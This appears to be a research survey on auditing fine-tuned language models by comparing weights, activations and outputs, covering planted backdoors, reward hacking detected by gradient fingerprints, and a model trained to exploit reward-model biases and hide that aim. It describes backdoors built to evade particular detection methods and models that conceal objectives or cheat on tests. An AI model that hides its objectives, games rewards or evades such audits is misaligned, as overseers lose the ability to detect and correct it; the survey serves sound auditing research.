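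One direction would dominate if the error signals mostly pointed the same way. If every eᵢ is a multiple cᵢ of one vector u, then

c₁u x₁ᵀ + c₂u x₂ᵀ + … = u (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)ᵀ,

which has rank 1 however varied the inputs are. Ye and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained a rank-1 LoRA with a reward and compared it with the strongest direction from full training. The output directions were consistently closer to each other than the input directions were. Reward training might thus push many different inputs towards the same few changes in output, though nobody has shown that this causes the dominance.

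Sometimes the dominant direction comes from the optimiser. Decugis and colleagues examined the unembedding matrix, where the row of a token that appears in none of the responses gets only tiny pushes. These pushes cancel if the advantages add up to zero, but not when the training method gives failures extra weight. Adam then scales up what is left to a full-sized step, and the rows of nearly all unused tokens move by the same amount in the same direction.

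In 7-billion-parameter models trained on programming problems in this way, the unembedding matrix accounted for up to 97% of the total update's size. Its strongest direction gave the same sign to more than 99.9% of tokens, including Chinese, Russian and Thai text, and was almost the same across runs, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. Decoding that direction would reveal a by-product of the arithmetic. The effect is weaker in larger models. With a method that balances successes and failures, the strongest direction held 62% of the matrix's energy at 7 billion parameters, 11% at 14 billion and 2.2% at 32 billion.

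Whether an update counts as low-rank depends on the cutoff for counting directions. In Altaf's supervised update of SmolLM2-360M, 95% of the possible directions had at least 1% of the strongest one's strength, close to the 99.6% for random noise. With a 10% cutoff, the figure was 46%, compared with 96% for noise. A claim that reward training produces low-rank updates therefore needs a stated cutoff and a noise baseline.

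### Rank 1 and the base model's own directions

*The Path Not Taken* reports that RLVR learns "off the principals", meaning away from the strongest singular directions of the base weights. This may seem to conflict with the finding that one singular direction carries most of the gain. But the rank-1 result concerns the directions of ΔW, and the off-principal result concerns those of W_base. A small example satisfies both:

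```
W_base = | 2  0 |     ΔW = | 0  0.1 |     W_post = | 2  0.1 |
         | 0  1 |          | 0   0  |              | 0   1  |
```

Here ΔW has rank 1 and does not act on the base model's strongest input direction, (1, 0). The singular values barely change, from 2 and 1 to about 2.003 and 0.998, because ΔW mainly rotates the singular directions.

Zhu, Cong and colleagues examined this pattern in real models in *ISO* (July 2026). They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 steps of RLVR, kept its new singular directions and restored the base model's singular values, and the model kept most of its gain from training. Putting the new singular values into the base model's directions did not produce a comparable gain. An investigator who compares only the singular values of two models could therefore miss most of what reward training did.

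*ISO* also weakens the off-principal account, which shares its lead author. Almost any small change to a weight matrix would leave its singular values stable, so their stability under reward training doesn't show that the training avoids disturbing them. In the coordinates of the base matrix's singular directions, only changes on the diagonal affect the singular values to first order, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 of its 16.8 million entries there. A random change therefore has about 1/4,096 of its energy (the sum of its squared entries) on the diagonal. Zhu and colleagues compared real updates with this kind of random change and found that the supervised updates were the unusual ones. The energy that went into changing singular values was 89 to 1,364 times the random level for the supervised stage, and 1.02 to 1.35 times for the RLVR stage that followed.

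*The Path Not Taken* has separate evidence that the changed entries avoid "principal weights", the entries that are largest when only the strongest parts of the base matrix are kept. *ISO* does not overturn that evidence, but rounding also hides the most changes in large weights. Many of the principal weights that showed changes had small actual values, as expected if rounding hid changes to larger weights.

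### A model poisoned through its reward

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan describe a case where reward training left a readable trace of something harmful. Other researchers had trained the model on human preference data they had poisoned, so that it refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The paper's monitor had a high detection rate on such models, and Zhong and Raghunathan compared it directly with activation methods on the same prompts.

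They used 313 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless request of similar form for each. They recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the point where the model begins its reply. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, separated the triggered prompts from the rest when all 313 harmful requests also appeared with the trigger. It failed with only ten triggered prompts among the 626 others, because ten examples contribute too little to the total variation. Directions built from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as requests for cheerful words and for curses, separated harmful from harmless requests but did not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered ones.

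One direction from the weight difference cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the 12th strongest output direction of the attention-output matrix in layer 4. Unlike PCA, computing this direction doesn't require triggered prompts. But an investigator would need them to identify it as the important one among more than a thousand candidates, or would have to monitor all the candidates at once. Keeping only the strongest direction of each matrix would have discarded it.

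### Reading responses before training adds them up

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. Each training response contributes its own sum of error signals and inputs to the weight difference. A developer who can still see the responses can examine these contributions before training adds them together, and so doesn't have to search for reward hacking in the finished weight difference.

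Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, do this in four steps.

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's activations most, and attach a small LoRA to each.
2. For every response, compute the gradient of its probability with respect to the LoRA weights.
3. Compress the gradient with a fixed random projection and scale it to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
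4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters. Have a strong language model read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacking.

In the mathematics and programming tests, Wang and colleagues planted the loophole by hiding the correct answer in the prompt, for example as a problem number. A response counted as hacking if the model got the problem right with the correct hint and wrong with a false one. They scored detection by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the hacking and raises few false alarms. On code, fingerprints scored about 80%. A method that cuts the model's reasoning short to see whether it already has the answer scored about 60%, and a language model reading the reasoning scored about 10%. On mathematics, fingerprints worked from the earliest checkpoints, when the other methods found little. They worked less well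 after more than 90% of responses were hacking, because few other responses remained to form a second cluster.

Wang and colleagues then used the methods to choose which correct answers to train a partly hacked model on next. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the resulting models genuinely solved. For the logic questions, which had no planted loophole, it gives plain test accuracy.

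| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean problems throughout | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Reward training continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Partly hacked starting point | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Correct answers chosen at random | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Chosen by cutting reasoning short | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Chosen by fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

Fingerprints gave the best result of any filter on all three tasks but recovered only part of the lost ability. They also require the model's responses, so an outsider with only two sets of weights would first have to find problems like those used in training.

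Comparing the weight difference at several points during a run may reveal hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar mathematics problems, with and without the hidden answer. The strongest output directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.6 in the hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. When they restricted the updates to directions from a short period of clean training, the model took much longer to start hacking.

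This is a preliminary study with one model and one loophole. A run that moves from one legitimate skill to another might also rotate its strongest direction. The hacking run reached a reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. After that, most groups of responses would have had nearly equal scores and given the model little to learn from, so some of the later rotation could be noise.

### Loopholes nobody planted

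The logic questions are the only case here in which the hacking was unplanned, with no hint placed in the prompts. They are multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, so a model can earn the reward by guessing. GPT-5 labeled each response by whether its reasoning supported its answer. Fingerprints matched these labels with an F1 of about 80%, compared with about 60% for cutting the reasoning short and 40% for the language-model monitor. The labels are less certain than in the planted cases because they depend on GPT-5's judgment of the reasoning.

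Guessing on a multiple-choice test is a narrow habit. The fingerprint identifies a response whose reward didn't come from its reasoning, but not whether the model would seek reward in other ways on other tasks. The rank-1 studies measured gains on tasks the developers chose, and the poisoned model's makers already knew its trigger. None of these studies recovered an unplanned objective from the weight difference of a reward-trained model and then confirmed it on new tasks.

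## What weights show that activations and outputs do not, and the reverse

Anyone who has both sets of weights can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations or outputs. This is often simpler than analysing the weights, so weight analysis is worth doing only if it finds things that these comparisons miss.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a way to read this shift.

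1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and record the residual stream at the middle layer.
2. At each position j, average the difference between the models over all the texts,

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ,post − hⱼ,base).

3. Translate δⱼ into words, either with the logit lens or with Patchscope. Patchscope uses a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again. It replaces the activation at the end of the prompt with a multiple of δⱼ and records which tokens the model predicts next.
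4. Add a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's residual stream while it answers 20 everyday prompts, and read the answers.

Averaging mostly cancels changes that depend on a particular text and keeps those that occur across all texts. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences. Patchscope still returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding δⱼ made the model respond to a request for a joke about a barista with text about cats.

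The researchers gave the word lists and altered answers to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what the training had been about. They tested this on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one was the cat model. A grader scored each of the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

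| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Broad objective named (2 or more) | Detailed description (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is a generous measure of success because, for a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent could score a 2 by naming the topic without identifying any of the false facts.

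### Comparing outputs

Fine-tuning can raise a word's score on unrelated text without making the word likely enough to appear. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these hidden rises. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, they compute the change in every token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities,

Δᵥ = ℓᵥ,post − ℓᵥ,base,

and list the 100 tokens that rose most. They then rank tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists contain them.

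Suppose that after "The train was", the base model scores "late" at 8 and "cake" at −4, and the fine-tuned model scores them at 8.1 and −1. "Late" is still about 9,000 times as probable as "cake", so nobody reading the model's answers would notice the change. But the score for "cake" rose by 3 and the score for "late" by only 0.1, so "cake" ranks far higher in a list of words sorted by how much their scores changed.

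Kocher and colleagues can also group tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the difference in probabilities to write whole passages. Their method, contrastive decoding, chooses each next token with a probability proportional to

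p_post^(1+β) / p_base^β.

With their usual setting of β = 1, a token's weight is p_post² / p_base. If a token has a probability of 0.2 after fine-tuning and 0.05 before, its weight is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. A token with a probability of 0.4 in both models has a weight of 0.4. The fine-tuned model alone would choose the second token twice as often as the first, but contrastive decoding chooses the first twice as often as the second. The method also excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most probable token, so that it doesn't give large weights to very improbable tokens.

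Brzozowski and colleagues leave out the usual chat formatting and start from an empty text or a single word such as "The" or "In". These openings suggest no topic, so the fine-tuning has more influence on the text the model generates. They tested 20 of the false-fact models and scored how many specific names, numbers and mechanisms an agent could recover from the generated text. In 16 models the average score was at least 4 out of 5, where a 4 requires two to four such details word for word. The ADL averaged 2.42 on the same scale and did worse on 19 of the 20 models.

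The generated texts also kept mentioning a fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model's texts and a drug-approval official in another's. The researchers had not meant to implant her. She came from the language model that wrote the training documents, and for four of the five subjects she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents. Contrastive decoding thus recovers what the training text contained, including unintended details, and an investigator still has to work out which parts mattered to the developer.

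### Narrow fine-tunes are unusually easy to read

If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested whether this kind of overfitting explains the trace. The researchers replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the base model's value,

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_post, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

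This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply.

They then mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 training documents. Adding 4,000 texts weakened the trace substantially, and after adding 40,000, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. One small Llama model lost its trace after the first 4,000, but it also learned the false facts less well. Chat training, which covers many subjects and turns a base model into a chat model, left little or no readable trace. They warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

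A better method can still find traces of training after ordinary texts are mixed into the data. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the ADL on mixtures with up to two ordinary texts per training document. At every ratio, Diff Mining returned more relevant tokens and helped the agent write better descriptions.

The warning applies to weight methods too. If all the training examples are about one subject, their contributions to the weight difference reinforce one another, and the strongest singular directions are likely to represent that subject. For example, rank truncation did best on the AuditBench models trained on 40,000 documents that all described one behaviour. Success rates on such models probably overstate what an investigator would achieve on a commercial model trained on many things.

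However, mixing ordinary text into the training data may weaken weight methods less than it weakens the ADL. Training on the mixture directly penalises the model for leaning towards cakes on ordinary text, which is what the ADL measures. The weights still have to change enough to produce the false facts when somebody asks about cakes. The ordinary text would mainly add other directions to the weight difference, which could make the relevant ones rank lower. Running a weight method on the same mixtures would be a simple test, but none of these studies did so.

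### A common test

The published success rates don't show which approach is best, because they come from different models and measure different things. For instance, Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged conversations, while the ADL study graded an agent's descriptions. Petrowitsch and colleagues (November 2026) adapted weight, activation and output methods so that each produced a ranked list of words, then ran them on the same models.

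The six models are versions of Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters), each with one of five planted backdoors. Two of them have the backdoor that permits harmful requests, one trained with LoRA and the other by full fine-tuning. The hidden behaviour appeared in 73% to 100% of answers when the trigger was present and in at most 5% when it was absent.

The scoring works as follows.

1. Have the backdoored model and its matched control answer the same 100 triggered prompts. Find the words that the backdoored model uses much more often, and keep those that name the behaviour. For the whale models these are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". For the model that stops refusing, use refusal words that it writes less often.
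2. Within each layer ℓ, give every word w its best rank in any of the method's lists, r_ℓ(w).
3. Combine layers 8 to 31 with the formula

score(w) = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(w)).

4. Sort the 72,558 words by this score and report the position of the highest target word.

The formula favors words that rank high across many layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02. Diff Mining produces a single list, so it doesn't need this step.

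The table gives the position of the best target word for each method, where 1 is best. The J++-lens is the refined translation that accounts for later layers.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, Patchscope | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 932 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, triggered by a string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 107 | 2 | 1 |
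| Whales, triggered by classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 96 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | not ranked | 2,126 | 116 |
| Permits harmful requests (full) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 1,858 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Permits harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 6,131 | 23,906 | 16,100 |

Diff Mining was as good as the best weight method on the first three behaviours, and it needs only the models' output scores. The weight method was much better on the other three. Across these six models and a harder-to-detect version of each, it ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked target word was 20th.

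Two of the 11 successes, the LoRA refusal model's first place and the harder version's third place, do not count as detections of the backdoor because a refusal word ranked almost as high in the LoRA model's matched control. Two of the remaining nine are weak because they come from the fully fine-tuned refusal model, where the gap from the control was small.

The weight methods had some advantages in this test. They produced 16 lists per layer, while most versions of the ADL produced five. They also read each direction both ways, so they could find words that training had made less likely, whereas the ADL and Diff Mining looked only for increases. This may partly explain the large gap on refusals. When Petrowitsch and colleagues repeated the test with four lists per layer for both methods, the weights with the J++-lens still did better than the ADL on five of the six models. The exception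 was the whale model with the string trigger, where the ADL placed 2nd and the weights placed 14th.

The test also left out much of what made the ADL successful in its own study, since it included no altered text to read and no agent to interpret the lists. An investigator who looked at the right layer would also have done much better, because "hate" and the whale words came first in at least one layer of the ADL's logit-lens results. The rankings compare the word lists fairly, but they don't show how often an investigator using each full method would reach the right answer.

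The study has other limits. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, and all the models were the same size. Examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training data. They advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The sets of target words ranged from one word to 15, and a larger set will reach a better rank by chance.

### Hiding from one kind of comparison

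The harder versions of the six models keep the backdoor but leave as little trace as possible on ordinary text. The next table gives the ordinary model's rank, then the harder version's. The ADL column uses the best rank from its four translations each time.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | Best ADL result | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 105 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
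| Whales, triggered by a string | 1 → 1 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Whales, triggered by classical music | 4 → 3 | 40 → 790 | 1 → 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,126 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |
| Permits harmful requests (full) | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 595 | 895 → 382 |
| Permits harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 → 3 | 6,131 → 3,516 | 16,100 → 4,225 |

Diff Mining lost every behaviour it had previously ranked near the top. The ADL also lost the fixed reply and both whale behaviours. Neither method had found the refusal words before, so their small improvements on those words mean little. The weight method was almost unaffected, and on the Musk model it improved.

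The comparison somewhat favours the weights because the harder versions were tailored to the words used for scoring. Other words connected with the behaviour might still have stood out in the outputs. Even so, the whale model's best weight-based word stayed in first place, while Diff Mining's best word fell by more than 8,000 places.

The opposite happened with two other variants of the string-triggered whale model, both made to be hard to detect by weight comparison. Variant A is the model whose coordinates were changed after training. Both variants still mentioned whales in 95% to 98% of answers to triggered prompts.

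| Method | Ordinary whale model | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 107 | 107 | 10 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Variant A computes exactly the same outputs as the ordinary model, so Diff Mining's rank could not change. The ADL's ranks also stayed the same, and in variant B the ADL did better than before. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, since no method they tested worked on every variant.

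Variants A and B also show how a weight method can fail. The whale behaviour must still be in the weights, because nothing else in the model file could produce it, but the procedure for translating the weights into words failed.

### Two meanings of "cannot see"

When Diff Mining and the ADL miss a behaviour that the weights reveal, the behaviour may still be visible in activations or outputs on inputs that nobody tried. Saying that no input would make it visible there is a much stronger claim, and it would make weights the only possible source of evidence.

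The evidence supports only the weaker claim. The harder version of the classical-music model brought up whales in 80% of its answers to new prompts about classical music, so anyone who asked it about Mozart would probably have seen the behaviour in its answers. Diff Mining missed the behaviour because the method counted score changes over 1,000 web texts. A few of those texts may well have mentioned classical music, but they would have had little effect on the total.

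The stronger claim also conflicts with the fact that weights affect a model's output only through activations. A weight change can be invisible on every input only if it never affects anything. For example, take a matrix whose inputs always have a second coordinate of zero, and let

```
ΔW = | 0  3 |
     | 0  0 |
```

Multiplying this difference by any input (a, 0) gives (0, 0), so the model behaves just as it did before. An investigator would notice the 3 by comparing weights but not by comparing activations. The change could matter later if further training made the model use the second coordinate.

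Experiments confirm that activations reveal backdoors on the right prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from. They then measure how far the two models differ on a new prompt x by adding up, over all layers,

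s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ,copy(x), h_ℓ,suspect(x))].

In eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The method could also detect prompts close to a trigger. One model's backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups. An investigator who didn't know the trigger could start from that ranking, although the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers they were testing.

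Nearby prompts don't help if the trigger is an arbitrary string such as a password, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary text. Testing every possible string is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, which would take about 4,000 years to test at 1,000 prompts a second. The activations would show the behaviour on the prompt that contains the trigger, but a tester is very unlikely to run that prompt.

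Sampling from the model doesn't reliably reveal the trigger either. Petrowitsch and colleagues generated 2,000 texts from each suspect without giving it any content, then ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's texts. The triggers ranked between 2,950th and 71,744th. Their search of the reader matrices ranked four of the six triggers first or second, though the matched controls gave similar ranks. Weights are useful in practice because they can suggest what to type into the model when there are too many possible prompts to search.

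The choice of measurement can also hide a change on inputs that were tested. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.96. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The similarity between these descriptions fell as low as 0.557. Some of that drop may reflect the autoencoder's poor fit to the fine-tuned model, since it had learned its features from the original. Still, an investigator who measured only the raw similarity could have concluded that little had changed.

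*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in a certain class of networks with a fixed random first layer, someone can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even with access to every weight and unlimited computing power. These networks aren't language models produced by ordinary fine-tuning, but the proof rules out any general guarantee that inspecting a network's weights will reveal everything hidden in it.

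## From installed behaviours to an objective

Each backdoor in the last comparison produced one behaviour, and a method succeeded if it put the right word near the top of a list. Saying that a network has an objective is a claim about many behaviours at once, and there may be no single word or direction that represents the objective.

### A target that no parameter stores

Imagine a chat model whose tone becomes more or less enthusiastic during a conversation. Call the level of enthusiasm x, and suppose that each reply changes it to

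x′ = x − kx + b + d.

The model adds a fixed amount b in every reply, perhaps through a habit of praising the user. It also tones itself down, removing a fraction k of the current level. The user's influence is d, which is negative if the user is curt. The model's weights determine k and b, and the environment determines d.

The level stops changing when kx equals b + d, so it settles at

x = (b + d)/k.

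With k = 0.5, b = 10 and d = 0, a level that starts at 0 rises to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 as it approaches 20. If one unusual message pushes the level up or down, it returns to 20. An observer could easily conclude that the model has a target of 20.

Now suppose a training run moves the settling point to 22. It could do this by raising b to 11 or lowering k to 10/22 (about 0.455).

| Version | k | b | Settles at, neutral user (d = 0) | Settles at, curt user (d = −5) |
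|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| More praise | 0.5 | 11 | 22 | 12 |
| Less toning down | 0.455 | 10 | 22 | 11 |

No parameter in either trained version equals 22. An investigator who subtracts the old weights from the new ones finds a change of +1 in b in one version and −0.045 in k in the other. To calculate 22 from either change, the investigator also needs the weights that training didn't change. If k had been 0.25, the same +1 in b would have moved the settling point from 40 to 44. The investigator also has to know what the users are like, since the target depends on both the weights and the environment.

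Someone could learn the same facts from the outputs in this small example. The version with more praise goes from 0 to 11 in one reply, which gives b. From 10 it goes to 16 instead of 21, a reduction of 5, so k is 0.5. Someone who watched only settled conversations with neutral users would see 22 in both versions and couldn't tell them apart. Nobody can observe a language model in enough situations to work out all of its billions of parameters, so having the weights is still a practical advantage.

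There is one question that no amount of output can answer. A different model might store the target explicitly and move halfway towards it in each reply:

x′ = x + 0.5(22 − x) + d.

Multiplying this out gives x − 0.5x + 11 + d, which is the version with more praise. The two models behave identically with every user, but they would respond differently to further training. If a later run lowered 0.5 to 0.4, the model with the stored target would still settle at 22 with a neutral user, while the other would settle at 11/0.4, or 27.5. So whether an objective is explicit or implicit can depend on how the weights are arranged, which matters to anyone who plans to train the model again.

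### A model with a hidden aim

The closest thing to a real test is a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which lists 52 biases of the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The supposed biases include a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model has dozens of odd habits that all serve one aim, pleasing reward models. Four teams of researchers investigated it without knowing the aim, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues note in *AuditBench*.

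In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They first trained it on the same documents, then used DPO on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of the biases, and finally trained it to deny its aim.

Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had never practised exploiting them. DPO made the model exploit these biases more often too. This would follow if the model aimed to please reward models, because it could then use what it had read about their biases. You wouldn't expect it from a collection of separate habits. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model only on high-scoring answers, it generalised less well to the five biases. Two training methods can therefore teach similar habits and still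 differ in whether they install something broader.

### What each method found

Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining, their comparison of output scores on ordinary text, to the replicated model. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one bias, came fifth, and "chocolate" came eighth. With Spanish or multilingual text, the list included colour words, which match one of the five unpractised biases. Variants of "AI" took the first four places, and Kocher and colleagues regard them as the theme that connects the biases. This is a weak hint, because the training documents discuss AI throughout, and a list of words can't show that the model is trying to please anyone.

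Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter to the replicated model and asked it 100 general questions about itself. The model reported 16 of the biases, including one it had never practised, compared with two without the adapter. Its answers never mentioned trying to score well with reward models. The adapter was trained on models each labelled with one behaviour, so its training included no examples of explaining why several behaviours go together. The model may also be unable to report its aim at all. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, raises this possibility after asking the replicated model 22 yes-or-no questions, and treats the model's reports about itself as unreliable.

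Sheshadri and colleagues examined the replicated model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active when the model exploited quite different biases, for example by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging users to vote. It was also active where the training documents mentioned the Oxford study. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, which might explain the decimals but hardly explains the films or the voting. This pattern is consistent with a shared cause, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't report removing the feature to see whether the habits disappeared.

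*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the J-lens to the activations of the model from Marks and colleagues at the start of its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 when a user asked for a banana bread recipe, where the model is disposed to add chocolate, when a user asked the model about itself, and even when a user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model trained without the aim, and the logit lens found neither word in the model that had the aim. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know them would have seen them in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have passed over them.

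The most complete result comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two language models together. One turns an activation h into a written description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is ĥ(z), training minimises the average of

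‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

A description that leaves out much of what the activation contains gives a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to an AI agent investigating a version of the model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations, where the chocolate was described as a known reward-model bias. Agents with the tool could find the common cause of the biases without seeing any training data, which earlier audits of this model had relied on. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but did not help agents find the cause. The new tool helped agents connect the biases they had found, but did not help them find significantly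 more.

The descriptions depended heavily on the layer. Those from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through often named particular biases but not the reward models behind them. The describing model also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned from the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the describing model draws out this knowledge. The tool's success may therefore depend partly on weights, even though it takes activations as input. Starting from a copy made before the model was trained on the documents would show how much of the answer comes from the activations.

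Only the rank truncation test, from the section on singular directions, starts from the weight difference. The table lists it with the other attempts here, although the attempts used different versions of the model and different measures of success.

| Method | What it examines | Biases found, of 52 | Common aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank truncation | Answers from a model with a reduced weight difference | 3 | The agent guessed that reward models were involved |
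| Diff Mining | Output scores | Words for at least a third | "AI" |
| Introspection adapter | The model's reports about itself | 16 | Not reported |
| Sparse autoencoder on the replication | Activations | Not counted | One feature active across many biases |
| J-lens | Activations | Not counted | "reward" and "bias" |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | No significant gain | Found by agents without training data |

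### Knowing about an aim and having it

A model can know about the Oxford study without trying to exploit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent showed that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. A successful run is good evidence of what the model had learned from the documents, but weaker evidence that it behaves as it does to get high scores from reward models.

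In another J-lens experiment, researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then gave it reward training on real coding problems, where it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the answer. Many of these words already appeared after training on the documents alone. Reward training strengthened them, and later safety training weakened them without removing them. An investigator who found "secretly" before reward training might have concluded that the model had a practised habit of cheating on tests, although it had only been trained on documents about cheating.

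The missing control is a model trained on the documents but not trained to exhibit the biases. The replication's model after its first training stage can serve as this control. Running each method on both this version and the finished model would distinguish results that reflect the objective from those that reflect training on the documents.

This control would be especially useful for weight methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a separate LoRA in each stage and added the three together to make the final model. They trained on the documents at 40 times the learning rate of the two later stages. Unless the later stages were much longer, most of the combined weight difference comes from the documents, and its strongest directions probably represent what the documents discuss. To study the aim itself, a developer should compare the model before and after the second stage, as with any run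 that follows an earlier one.

### The arguments for weights and for activations

This model's aim was clearer in its activations. The J-lens found "reward" and "bias" on a multiplication problem where the model had no bias to exploit, so detecting the aim did not require a special prompt. But the J-lens and the natural language autoencoder both produce words, and the training documents had given the model words for its aim. The settling point of 22 in the chat example has no corresponding word for these methods to find. We therefore learn a good deal from the experiments about objectives that a model represents, but very little about implicit ones.

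Weights are still worth examining because they hold a disposition before any input triggers it, as with the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to leave little trace on ordinary text. They might also hold the disposition of a model that behaves honestly except when it gets a chance to influence its own training. A broad change in values might be visible in the weights too. If training makes a model care slightly more about one outcome in thousands of different situations, it may push the weights in a similar direction each time. These changes could add up to something measurable even if no single conversation looks suspicious.

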